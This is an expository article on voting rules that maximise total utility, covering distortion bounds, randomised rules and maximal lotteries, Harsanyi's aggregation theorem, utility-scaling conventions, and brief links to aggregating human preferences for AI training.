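# Voting rules that maximise total utility, and their use in combining human preferences

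## What does it mean for a voting rule to maximise total utility?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group of people with different preferences can reach one decision. The group may be a country electing a president or a few colleagues choosing where to have lunch. The options are called *alternatives*, and a *social choice function*, or voting rule, is a procedure for selecting one of them based on what the voters report. By convention, n is the number of voters and m is the number of alternatives.

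A utilitarian judges a rule by how much good its choices do in total. On this view each voter i has a *utility function*, which gives every alternative x a number uᵢ(x) for how good x would be for that voter. The *social welfare* of x is the sum of these numbers:

SW(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

The utilitarian rule picks the alternative with the greatest social welfare, which is the sum of all n voters' utilities for that alternative. Average utility is this sum divided by n, so it ranks the alternatives in the same order. Jeremy Bentham proposed at the end of the 18th century that governments should aim at the greatest sum of individual utilities. Anyone who knew all the utilities could apply the rule by adding them up. But most elections and surveys collect only rankings or first choices, and a rule that works from rankings can pick an alternative with much lower social welfare than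 the best one.

### Five voters and three alternatives

Suppose that five voters have to choose among A, B and C, and that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three voters | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Each of the other two | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Social welfare | 1.40 | 2.85 | 0.75 |

B maximises total utility by a wide margin, because three voters only slightly prefer A to B, while the other two strongly prefer B. If the five voters submit rankings instead, three rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C.

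Plurality, which elects the alternative that most voters rank first, picks A by 3 to 2. The *Borda count* gives an alternative m−1 points for each voter who ranks it first, m−2 for each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0 for last place. It also picks A, by 8 points to 7. In pairwise majority votes, A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 5 to 0. All three methods therefore pick A, which has a welfare of 1.40, even though B has a welfare of 2.85, about 2.04 times as high.

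Plurality and the Borda count are both *scoring rules*: they give points for each position in a voter's ranking and add the points up. Plurality's points are 1, 0, …, 0. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) introduced the *harmonic rule*, with points 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/m. Each number is the most that an alternative in that position could be worth to a voter whose utilities add up to 1. If x is in k-th place, k−1 other alternatives are worth at least as much to the voter, so x is worth at most 1/k. In the example, A gets 4 points, B 3.5 and C about 1.67, so A wins again.

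Position does carry some information about strength of preference, though. Suppose the two B supporters move A from second place to last, so that they rank B, C, A. A still beats both B and C by 3 to 2, but the Borda count now favours B by 7 points to 6. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) uses these rankings to show that the Borda count can pass over an alternative that wins every majority vote. A utilitarian may well side with the Borda count here. It treats the gap between first and last place as a sign that the two voters have a lot at stake, which is correct if their utilities are now 0.10 for C and 0 for A.

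### Why rules work from rankings

*Voting with Intensive Preferences*, by Kahng, Latifian and Shah, gives an example of what a ranking leaves out. A student named Meera ranks four restaurants b, d, c, a. She is vegetarian, and c and a have little on the menu for her, so she much prefers her second choice to her third. The Borda count still awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which treats the gaps between consecutive choices as equal.

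Some researchers recommend range voting, in which each voter gives every alternative a mark, say from 1 to 10, which comes close to asking for utilities directly. Most of the literature takes rankings as its input instead, and Boutilier and colleagues give the usual reasons. People find it hard to put a number on how much they value something and much easier to say which of two things they prefer. Much of the available data also consists of choices, which show what people prefer but not how strongly. Boutilier and colleagues take this from behavioural economics and decision analysis and did not test it. Brandt adds that even people who feel able to assign utilities are prone to do it arbitrarily. Software agents may know their utilities exactly, but Caragiannis and Procaccia point out that communicating a full utility function can be difficult where bandwidth is scarce. When people compare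 answers to train an AI model, they likewise mark which answer is better but not by how much.

No rule that takes only rankings as input can recover the missing information. The five rankings would be the same if the three A supporters had utilities of 0.80 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for C, and the two B supporters had 0.55 for B, 0.45 for A and 0 for C. A would then have a welfare of 3.30 and B only 1.55. The rule receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output, but A is the wrong output in the first case and B is wrong in the second.

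### Distortion

If no such rule is always right, one can still ask how wrong a rule can be. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced the measure that most later work uses. They had software agents in mind, which attach an exact utility to each candidate although the election uses only the order. Call a set of utilities *consistent* with a set of rankings if no voter gives an alternative less utility than one that the voter ranks below it (ties are allowed). The *distortion* of a rule f is then

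distortion(f) = sup SW(x*) / SW(f(σ))

where σ is a set of rankings, f(σ) is what the rule chooses from them, and x* is the alternative with the greatest social welfare. The supremum, or worst case, runs over all sets of rankings and all utilities consistent with them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that the rule can end up with a quarter of the welfare that was there to be had. The same ratio makes sense for one fixed set of rankings, with only the utilities varying.

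The measure needs a common scale for different people's utilities. Without one, no deterministic rule has bounded distortion, as *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes. According to Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, the most widely used condition is that each voter's utilities add up to 1. The five-voter example meets this condition.

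With those five rankings, A does worst if the two B supporters put all their utility on B and the three A supporters are indifferent, giving 1/3 to each alternative. A then has a welfare of 1 and B has 3, so the distortion of choosing A is 3. B does worst if the three A supporters put everything on A and the two B supporters are indifferent. B then has 2/3 and A has 3⅔, a ratio of 5.5. Choosing C offers no guarantee, since C may be worth nothing to anybody. So a designer who has only the rankings, must name one alternative, and wants the best guarantee will name A. With the utilities in the table, however, the best alternative has 2.04 times the welfare of A. Low distortion limits the loss in the worst case, but it does not make the chosen alternative a good guess at which one is actually best.

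A voting rule that uses only rankings can lose welfare even when there are just two alternatives and voters are evenly split. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with outcomes a and b. If the rule picks a, the voters who preferred a may have been nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each outcome, while the others had a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. Choosing a then produces only about a third of the possible welfare. If the rule picks b, the opposite utilities would lead to the same loss.

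### Randomised rules

A *randomised rule* outputs probabilities over the alternatives instead of a single winner, and its distortion is calculated from expected welfare, the average of the alternatives' welfare weighted by those probabilities. Randomising helps because no single set of utilities makes both A and B terrible choices. If a fair coin decides between A and B in the five-voter example, expected welfare with the utilities in the table is 2.125, and the loss factor falls from 2.04 to 1.34. The worst case over all consistent utilities falls from 3 to about 1.69.

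Scoring rules can also be randomised, picking each alternative with probability proportional to its points. The randomised harmonic rule picks A with probability of about 44%, B 38% and C 18%. Expected welfare is then 1.84, a loss factor of 1.55. That beats choosing A outright but not the coin toss, because the rule gives an 18% chance to C, which every voter ranks last.

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) acknowledge that choosing the US president by lottery would be highly controversial. They think a lottery suits a group that repeatedly makes the same sort of decision, such as where to have lunch, because luck evens out over many rounds. They also point out that the probabilities can instead represent shares of a budget or of time on a playlist.

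### Majority votes, cycles and maximal lotteries

A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that beats every other one in a majority vote between the two. In the five-voter example A is the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet winner does not always give the greatest welfare. There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose two voters rank X, Y, Z, two rank Y, Z, X, and one ranks Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y by 3 to 2, Y beats Z by 4 to 1, and Z beats X by 3 to 2, so whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another.

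A lottery gets around this. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an alternative, and the player whose alternative wins the majority vote collects the margin from the other: 1 for X against Y, 3 for Y against Z, 1 for Z against X. The game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), and it amounts to rock-paper-scissors with one of the three wins paying triple. A player who always names the same thing will lose to an opponent who expects it. But a player who names X with probability 3/5 and Y and Z with probability 1/5 each breaks even on average against anything:

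- against X: −1/5 + 1/5 = 0
- against Y: 3/5 − 3/5 = 0
- against Z: −3/5 + 3/5 = 0

This equilibrium strategy is the *maximal lottery*, a lottery over alternatives that no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. Brandt works through the same rankings. X gets the most weight, even though Y has the one big victory, because only Z beats X, and Y's big win over Z makes Z dangerous to name. The Borda count would pick Y instead.

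In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) trace maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and with an odd number of voters there is exactly one. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery assigns it probability 1. According to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, most real political elections seem to have a Condorcet winner, so a group using maximal lotteries in them would seldom have to draw lots.

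Like the Condorcet winner, though, a maximal lottery depends only on how many voters prefer one alternative to another. With the five voters of the first example, it picks A for certain and falls short of the maximum total utility by the same factor of 2.04 as plurality.

### Axioms, and votes as evidence

Much of social choice theory judges rules by *axioms*, properties that a good rule ought to have, rather than by utilities. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the best-known result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains. When there are three or more alternatives, no method of forming a group ranking can at once handle any individual rankings, respect unanimity, have no dictator, and compare two alternatives only by how people rank those two.

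Axioms can also identify a unique rule. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig required that when two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, the merged electorate chooses it too. They also required that adding near-copies of one alternative doesn't change the probabilities of the others, and that the copies divide their probability as they would if they were the only alternatives. Under mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies both requirements. This is a strong reason to favour them if one values this kind of consistency, but it doesn't show how much welfare a group loses by using them. Distortion measures that loss but requires stronger assumptions. Boutilier and colleagues list three: utilities exist, comparing them between people makes sense, and their sum is the right goal. They concede that none of these holds in every setting. Someone who rejects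 comparing utilities between people has good reason to stay with axioms.

Another tradition, also from the 18th century, treats voting as a search for a correct answer. It assumes that one alternative is objectively best and that each voter is more likely than not to judge any pair correctly. The rule should then return the answer that the votes make most likely. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better one before the vote, and that each of the five voters independently has a 60% chance of judging correctly. If A wins by 3 to 2, the probability that A is better is 0.6. The strength of the two dissenters' feelings doesn't change this probability, unless strong feeling is a sign of better judgement. For a utilitarian, nobody in the example is mistaken, and the strength of the two voters' preference for B decides the outcome.

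Boutilier and colleagues, who published a first version of their paper in 2012, also use the word "optimal", but to mean optimal for welfare. Procaccia and Rosenschein had mostly measured how much welfare deterministic rules can lose, and had kept those losses small by assuming utilities of a very particular shape. Boutilier and colleagues allowed lotteries, assumed much less about the utilities, and asked which rule to design. Their answer depends on what the designer knows. A designer who knows only the rankings and the common scale of the utilities should minimise distortion for each set of rankings. One who knows the probability distribution of utilities should maximise expected welfare, and one who has only a sample of past utilities can try to learn a good scoring rule from it.

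## Why add up utilities, and how are different people's utilities put on one scale?

Anyone who judges voting rules by distortion assumes that the sum of utilities is the right goal. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this goal, starting from how people rank gambles.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If a voter likes B best and A least, with C in between, we can measure how close C comes to B by offering the voter a choice between C for certain and a lottery that yields B with probability p and A otherwise. If the voter finds the two equally good at p = 0.9, C has utility 0.9 on a scale where A is 0 and B is 1. Economists call such numbers *von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities*. They exist if the voter's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory: the voter can rank any two lotteries, the rankings are transitive, they don't jump when probabilities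 change slightly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes which of them is better (the *independence* axiom). Such a voter always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a modern statement of Harsanyi's theorem. Its premises are:

- Each individual's preferences over lotteries obey the expected-utility axioms.
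- So do the preferences of society, or of an observer who judges on society's behalf.
- If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as q, then so does society, and if someone also strictly prefers p, society strictly prefers it (the *Pareto* principle).
- For each individual there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.

The social utility V of any lottery p must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights and a constant that affects no comparison:

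V(p) = w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + … + wₙvₙ(p) + c

None of the premises mentions addition, so it is worth seeing where the sum comes from. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people, Ann and Bob, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Write S(a, b) for the social utility when Ann has utility a and Bob has b, and let S(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. The first leads to (a, b) or (0, 0), and the second to (a, 0) or (0, b). Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0 in both. Both people are indifferent, so by the Pareto principle society is too:

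½S(a, b) + ½S(0, 0) = ½S(a, 0) + ½S(0, b)

So S(a, b) = S(a, 0) + S(0, b). While Bob stays at 0, only Ann's preferences count, and she is indifferent between having utility a for certain and having a probability a of getting 1 and otherwise getting 0. S(a, 0) is therefore a times S(1, 0), and by the same reasoning S(0, b) is b times S(0, 1). Social utility is thus a weighted sum of a and b, with weights S(1, 0) and S(0, 1).

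*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the Pareto principle is violated only slightly, social utility is still close to a weighted sum. Harsanyi's result is also compatible with Arrow's impossibility theorem. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) note in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that Harsanyi considers only expected-utility preferences and drops Arrow's requirement that society compare two alternatives solely by how people rank those two.

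### The weights

A society that gives Ann a weight of 100 and Bob a weight of 1 satisfies every premise. Requiring equal weights has no definite effect until each person's utilities have a fixed unit, and expected-utility theory doesn't supply one. It leaves the zero point and the unit arbitrary for each person, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The voter with utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 for A, C and B makes the same choices as one with utilities of 0, 9 and 10, or of 5, 14 and 15. The zero point doesn't affect which option has the highest total, since adding 5 to all of one person's utilities raises every total by 5. But multiplying one person's utilities by 10 gives that person ten times as much influence on the totals, which can change which option wins.

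Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey give an example with two equally large populations that must choose between a and b, where b has utility 0 for everybody. In the first population, 90% of people have utility 1 for a and 10% have −1. In the second, 30% have 1 and 70% have −1. The average utility of a is 0.8 in the first population and −0.4 in the second, so a wins. If people in the second population care three times as much, their average is −1.2 and b wins, even though everybody's individual choices would be the same as before.

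Harsanyi's other argument does lead to equal weights. It is based on what a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer if they had an equal chance of taking anyone's place, complete with that person's tastes. This observer has to compare being Ann with an apple to being Bob with a strawberry, so the argument requires comparisons between people that the aggregation theorem doesn't supply. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach equal weights by assuming that people's levels of well-being are comparable and that swapping two people's levels leaves an outcome equally good.

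### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but objected to calling the result utilitarianism, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between lotteries and may not measure a person's welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people each have a well-being of 5, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other 0, the total is about 3.16. The equal outcome is better by Harsanyi's sum, but a classical utilitarian, who adds up well-being itself, considers the two equally good. Philosophers call the first view *prioritarianism* because it gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. John Weymark later strengthened the objection by pointing out that any increasing transformation of a person's utilities represents the same preferences, and that after a nonlinear one the social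 ranking no longer takes the form of a sum.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer by starting from a classical utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Given enough diversity in people's preferences, they prove that the welfare numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that anyone else who accepts the premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same numbers. The result applies only if such an extension exists. In the square-root example none does, because the individuals are averse to risks with their well-being and someone who adds up well-being can't respect that aversion. A classical utilitarian would then have to give up either ranking by total well-being or one of Harsanyi's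 premises.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, doubts that there was a definite quantity for Harsanyi to have failed to measure. People could say that one life was better than another, but before decision theory "well-being" had no settled meaning that made one gain exactly twice as large as another. On this view, using lotteries to supply that meaning is a legitimate way to make utilitarianism precise, and the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". Greaves concedes that the theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism. Whoever is right, utilities inferred from gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk, so those attitudes affect the result of any rule that adds the utilities up.

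Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that society's preferences should satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose that policy 1 gives Ann utility 1 and Bob 0, and policy 2 does the reverse. With equal weights, the total is 1 whether society adopts policy 1 outright or tosses a coin between the two. Diamond thought the coin toss better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. A society that agrees violates the axiom, since it finds the two policies equally good but a mixture of them better than either. A defender of the axiom can answer that once the coin has landed, one person has everything and the other nothing, as they would if society had chosen a policy outright. That answer is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks having had a chance matters in itself.

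Greaves mentions a similar doubt about the Pareto principle for lotteries, which is that people who value equality for its own sake have reason to reject it. They may prefer a coin toss that makes Ann and Bob both happy or both unhappy to one that makes exactly one of them happy, although each person has the same chance of being happy in either case. The proof requires society to be indifferent between the two tosses.

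### Comparing one person with another

In the encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. To answer this, he must compare utility *differences*, or how much each friend would gain. Adding up utilities requires only this kind of comparison, not a comparison of *levels*, such as whether one friend is happier than another to begin with.

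The economist Lionel Robbins influentially argued in 1932 that comparing different people's utilities is meaningless, since nobody can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that people's tastes depend on their genes, upbringing and experience according to psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We understand these laws poorly, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He admits that we may be unable to settle some cases, such as whether admirers of an esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they say.

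In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing people's utilities using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, a unit that goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, with this unit, a more sensitive person gains more well-being from the same improvement in circumstances.

In some problems, people's utilities already share a unit. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes two people bargaining over an item that one values at $100 and the other at $50. Giving it to the first person seems reasonable because they value it more, but rescaling both valuations to the same maximum removes that difference. Distances on a map also share a unit and need no rescaling. Voters' utilities for candidates or policies usually have no such unit, so the designer has to choose a convention for putting them on one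 scale.

### Unit-sum and unit-range

Under *unit-sum* scaling, the convention from the previous section, each voter's utilities add up to 1. Under *unit-range* scaling, each voter's worst alternative has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. *Relative utilitarianism* is the rule that adds up unit-range utilities and picks the alternative with the greatest total.

The choice between the conventions can decide the outcome. Suppose three voters have utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B and C, while four voters have 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.9 for C. Each voter's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so relative utilitarianism leaves them unchanged and picks B. Unit-sum scaling divides each of the four voters' utilities by 1.9, giving about 0.53 for B and 0.47 for C, so A wins.

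| Scaling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-range | 3 | 4 | 3.60 |
| Unit-sum | 3 | 2.11 | 1.89 |
| Unit-sum, without C | 3 | 4 | – |
| Unit-range, with D added | 5 | 4 | 3.80 |

The third row shows why. Without C, the four voters put their whole unit on B, and B wins. When C is available, they must divide the unit between B and C because they like both, much as similar candidates split the vote in a plurality election.

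Unit-range scaling avoids this, but adding an alternative that everyone likes less than another can change the winner. Suppose the three A supporters like a new alternative D no better than B or C, and the other four voters place it as far below A as A is below B. Everyone prefers A to D, but D stretches the four voters' scale. Their utilities become 0 for D, 0.5 for A, 0.95 for C and 1 for B, so A overtakes B. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces the observation that 0–1 scaling is sensitive to such dominated alternatives back to Arrow in 1951.

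The two conventions also differ in how they treat people with little at stake. In the previous section's five-voter example, the gap between a voter's best and worst utilities was 0.15 for each A supporter and 0.90 for each B supporter, so an A supporter had a sixth as much influence on the totals. Unit-range scaling stretches both gaps to 1. B still wins, but by 4 to 3.22 instead of 2.85 to 1.40.

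### Axioms for relative utilitarianism

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) showed that weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, applied to preferences over lotteries, single out relative utilitarianism. The paper mainly weakens Arrow's condition about irrelevant alternatives, so that social preferences can depend on how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. The original condition rules this out because measuring that strength requires comparing the two alternatives with others.

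In an example by David Pearce, option x gives four kindergarten children 1001 toys each, and a fifth child dies of an illness. Option y gives the four 1000 toys each, and the fifth child is cured. Four of the five prefer x. We cannot tell from their rankings of x and y alone that these four barely care which option is chosen, but we can tell from their preferences among x, y and dying themselves.

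Peitler and Schlag (2024) discuss this example in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. They require social preferences to obey the expected-utility axioms, respect the Pareto principle and treat everyone alike. They then relax Arrow's conditions in two ways, each of which leads to a sum of 0–1 utilities if there are enough possible alternatives. In one version, the scale runs from the worst to the best alternative on the *menu*, the set from which society is choosing. Removing an alternative then makes no difference if every voter considers it equivalent to some lottery over the rest. In the seven-voter example, this is true of C but not of D, because four voters consider D worse than every other alternative. In the other version, which is also Dhillon and Mertens's rule, the scale covers every *possible* alternative. Removing D from the ballot then changes nothing, but somebody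 has to decide which alternatives count as possible.

Karni and Weymark add only one axiom to Harsanyi's. Under this axiom, society must be indifferent between p and q if one person prefers p, another prefers q equally strongly, and everyone else is indifferent. They measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another by asking what change in the probability of getting their best alternative rather than their worst would be worth as much to them. For each of the four voters above, getting B instead of C is worth a change of 0.1. Karni and Weymark say that using this measure to compare different people is a normative judgement, and that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not. The axioms show which scale follows from a commitment to equal treatment, but not how much better each person's life would actually go.

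The arguments for unit-sum scaling are more practical. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares it to giving each voter one vote to spread over the alternatives. The scaling also stops people from gaining influence by reporting enormous numbers. Aziz adds an argument that doesn't require comparisons between people. If an outcome achieves a fraction α of the greatest possible total on the normalised scale, no other outcome can give everyone at least 1/α times as much utility and someone more, because its total would then exceed the greatest possible. Multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't affect this guarantee. So a rule with a distortion of 2 never chooses an outcome when another would more than double everyone's utility, whatever units they use. This guarantee is much weaker than achieving half the greatest total, but it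 holds even for someone who agrees with Robbins.

### Combining choices instead of utilities

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey avoid the scaling problem by averaging people's choices. In their model each person's choices are partly random, so someone offered x and y might take x 70% of the time. (A "person" can also stand for a population in which 70% would take x.) The planner's choices are also partly random. Their Pareto condition requires that if everyone chooses x more often than y from some menu, the planner does too, and that if everyone is at least twice as likely to choose x as y, the planner is too. The same applies to every other linear inequality between choice probabilities that holds for everyone.

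They prove that a planner satisfies this condition exactly when the planner's random utility function is a weighted average of the individuals' random utility functions. Roughly, if it were not such an average, some statement about choice frequencies from some menu would hold for every individual but not for the planner. In effect, the planner draws a person at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and makes that person's choice. This rule is called *random dictatorship*.

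With equal weights, the planner in their two-population example picks a with probability 60%, the average of 90% and 30%. Tripling the second population's utilities does not change this probability. In Diamond's case, the planner picks each policy half the time, as Diamond wanted.

The paper calls this rule utilitarian, but it doesn't maximise total utility. With seven equally weighted voters, it picks A with probability 3/7 and B with probability 4/7. Expected welfare is then about 3.57 out of a possible 4 on the unit-range scale, and about 2.49 out of 3 on the unit-sum scale. The lottery therefore guarantees at least 83% of the maximum whichever of the two scales is right, compared with 75% from always choosing A and 70% from always choosing B. Someone who knew the right scale could do better by choosing the winner on that scale.

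The authors also use their theorem to justify judging price changes by the median person's gain or loss instead of the average. They recalculated the cost to Americans of the 1980s limits on Japanese car exports. Among consumers with some prospect of buying a car, the average loss was $319, while the median loss was zero to the nearest dollar.

### Maximin and the Nash product

People who agree on a scale may still not want to add utilities. *Maximin*, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, favours the alternative that gives the worst-off person the highest utility. The *Nash product*, or Nash welfare, multiplies people's utilities. Suppose that option P gives two people utilities of 10 and 1, and option Q gives them 5 each. The sum favours P, by 11 to 10. Maximin favours Q, by 5 to 1, and so does the Nash product, by 25 to 10. If Q gave them only 3 each, the Nash product would favour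 P, by 10 to 9, while maximin would still favour Q.

Each objective requires something different of the utility scale. Maximin has to compare people's levels, as Harsanyi points out. The Nash product needs no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by 7 multiplies every product by 7. Aziz mentions that Spliddit, a website for dividing goods fairly, relies on it. But it does need a meaningful zero. Add 10 to all of the second person's utilities in the original example, and P wins by 110 to 75. (The feedback a designer must collect also depends on the objective.)

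Harsanyi's impartial observer would choose P, since an equal chance of being either person gives an expected utility of 5.5, against 5 for Q. Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but had them pick the option whose worst position is best, which is Q. Greaves notes that this replaces standard decision theory with a highly unusual alternative. Harsanyi and Rawls therefore disagree about how much caution is reasonable when one's whole life is at stake.

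People who design rules to maximise the sum of utilities tend to recommend that goal for lower-stakes decisions. Boutilier and colleagues name recommender systems, web search and product design, where the aim is usually to serve users as well as possible overall. They also have public policy and corporate decisions in mind. They say their method of learning a rule from sampled utilities could also be used for maximin.

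Machine-learning researchers have since adopted the same target. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, want language models to follow the average utility of their users, and cite Harsanyi in support. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how to compare one user's utility with another's, so they build a comparison into their model. They assume that random error of the same size affects everyone's choices, and use the size of that error as the common unit. A user who picks the same answer more consistently is therefore treated as caring about it more.

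## How close can a rule that sees only rankings come in the worst case?

On the unit-sum scale, the lowest distortion a rule can guarantee depends on m, the number of alternatives, and researchers usually give it as a rate of growth. A distortion "of order m²" stays between two fixed multiples of m² as m grows. Rules that name a single winner give very weak guarantees, and lotteries give much stronger ones.

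### Rules that name a single winner

Suppose half the voters rank a first and the other half rank b first. A deterministic rule must pick one winner, say a. Boutilier and colleagues consider the case in which a's supporters are indifferent, with utility 1/m for each of the m alternatives, while b's supporters have utility 1 for b and 0 for everything else. The total utility of b is then m + 1 times that of a.

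Spreading the first places over more alternatives costs roughly another factor of m. Anshelevich and colleagues describe the construction, which is easiest to follow with ten alternatives and 80 voters. Eight of the alternatives are each the favourite of ten voters. The other two, X and Y, are nobody's favourite, but the supporters of four of the favourites rank X second, and the supporters of the other four rank Y second. A deterministic rule has two options:

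- It can pick X or Y. If every voter has put all their utility on their favourite, the winner is worth nothing to anybody and the distortion is infinite.
- It can pick a favourite, say P, whose supporters rank X second. Those ten voters may be indifferent among all ten alternatives, which gives P a welfare of 1 if nobody else cares for it. The 40 voters who rank Y second may split their utility equally between their favourite and Y. Y then has a welfare of 21.

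With m alternatives and enough voters, the same pattern gives a ratio of at least m(m−2)/4, so no deterministic rule can guarantee anything better.

Plurality comes within a constant factor of this limit. Its winner has at least n/m first places. Each voter's values for the m alternatives sum to 1, so the voter's favourite is worth at least 1/m. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m², while no alternative's welfare can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². If there are fewer voters than alternatives, the winner still has at least one first place, and the bound becomes nm. This is why *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* gives plurality's distortion as order min(n, m)·m.

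Plurality uses only first choices, so the rest of the ranking can't improve a deterministic rule's guarantee by more than a constant factor (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023, *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*).

### The Borda count and Condorcet winners

A rule has unbounded distortion if it ever elects an alternative that nobody ranks first, an observation that Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) use in *Distortion in Online Voting*. Three voters and four alternatives are enough to catch the Borda count doing so:

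| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | X | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | X | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | X | A | B |

X wins under Borda, with 6 points to the others' 4 each. X also beats each of the others by 2 votes to 1, so every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner picks it too. A maximal lottery gives X probability 1, so randomising doesn't always avoid this choice. Yet if each voter cares only about their first choice, X has a welfare of 0 and the others have 1 each.

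The ratio of A's welfare to X's can be arbitrarily large even when X's welfare is above zero. If each voter has utilities of 0.98, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, from first choice to last, A has 33 times the welfare of X, and the ratio grows as the second choice becomes less valuable.

Whether this counts against the Borda count or against judging rules by their worst case depends partly on how plausible such all-or-nothing utilities are. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which they arise naturally. Project leaders rank several ways of dividing a budget, and each prefers divisions that give their own project more money. But a project may be worth nothing unless it gets enough to be completed, and its leader may not yet know how much that is. If each project gets enough only under its leader's favourite division, a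 compromise that every leader ranks second completes no project.

X can be an excellent choice when voters value their second choices. If each voter's utilities are 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 and 0, X has a welfare of 1.47 and each of the others has 0.51. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) objects that distortion measures a rule only by the electorate on which it does worst, however rare, and so may not explain why some rules succeed in practice. Boutilier and colleagues call their own worst-case model the least practical of their three, and prove that the Borda count is the best rule on average if utilities are independent and uniformly distributed. They also cite early empirical work in which plurality produced less welfare than other rules, although its worst-case guarantee is nearly the best of any deterministic rule. Distortion also depends on the assumptions about utilities.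 Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative with the most pairwise wins, has unbounded distortion here but a distortion of 5 when preferences reflect distances.

Even on average, a rule that uses only rankings can fall far short of the best alternative. Caragiannis and Fehrs consider voters whose utility for each alternative is 1 with probability 1/(nm) and 0 otherwise, without scaling each voter's utilities to sum to 1. Typically only about one voter has a nonzero utility for any alternative, and the rest rank the alternatives at random. The best alternative then has an expected welfare of at least 0.63, but in a large electorate no rule that uses only rankings achieves an expected welfare above 4/m, which is 0.04 with 100 alternatives. If utilities are instead spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, an alternative picked at random has at least half the expected welfare of the best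 one.

So the Borda count and Condorcet rules are risky when the designer has no idea how much voters value their second choices. But the three-voter example is little reason to give these rules up if the designer knows that compromises usually please people.

### Why lotteries do better

A lottery can limit the worst-case loss, as the coin toss did in the five-voter example. The simplest lottery ignores the ballots and picks each alternative with probability 1/m. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, so a random alternative is worth 1/m to each voter on average, and expected welfare is n/m. The best alternative has welfare of at most n, so the distortion is m. With 100 alternatives, this lottery guarantees 1% of the greatest possible welfare, while no deterministic rule can guarantee more than about 0.04%. Few people would want to replace elections with a random draw on that basis, which is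 a good reason not to treat a worst-case guarantee as a recommendation.

Using the ballots doesn't always improve the guarantee either. Random dictatorship, which elects a random voter's favourite, has distortion of order m√m, according to Gkatzelis and colleagues. For large m, this is worse than the distortion from ignoring the ballots.

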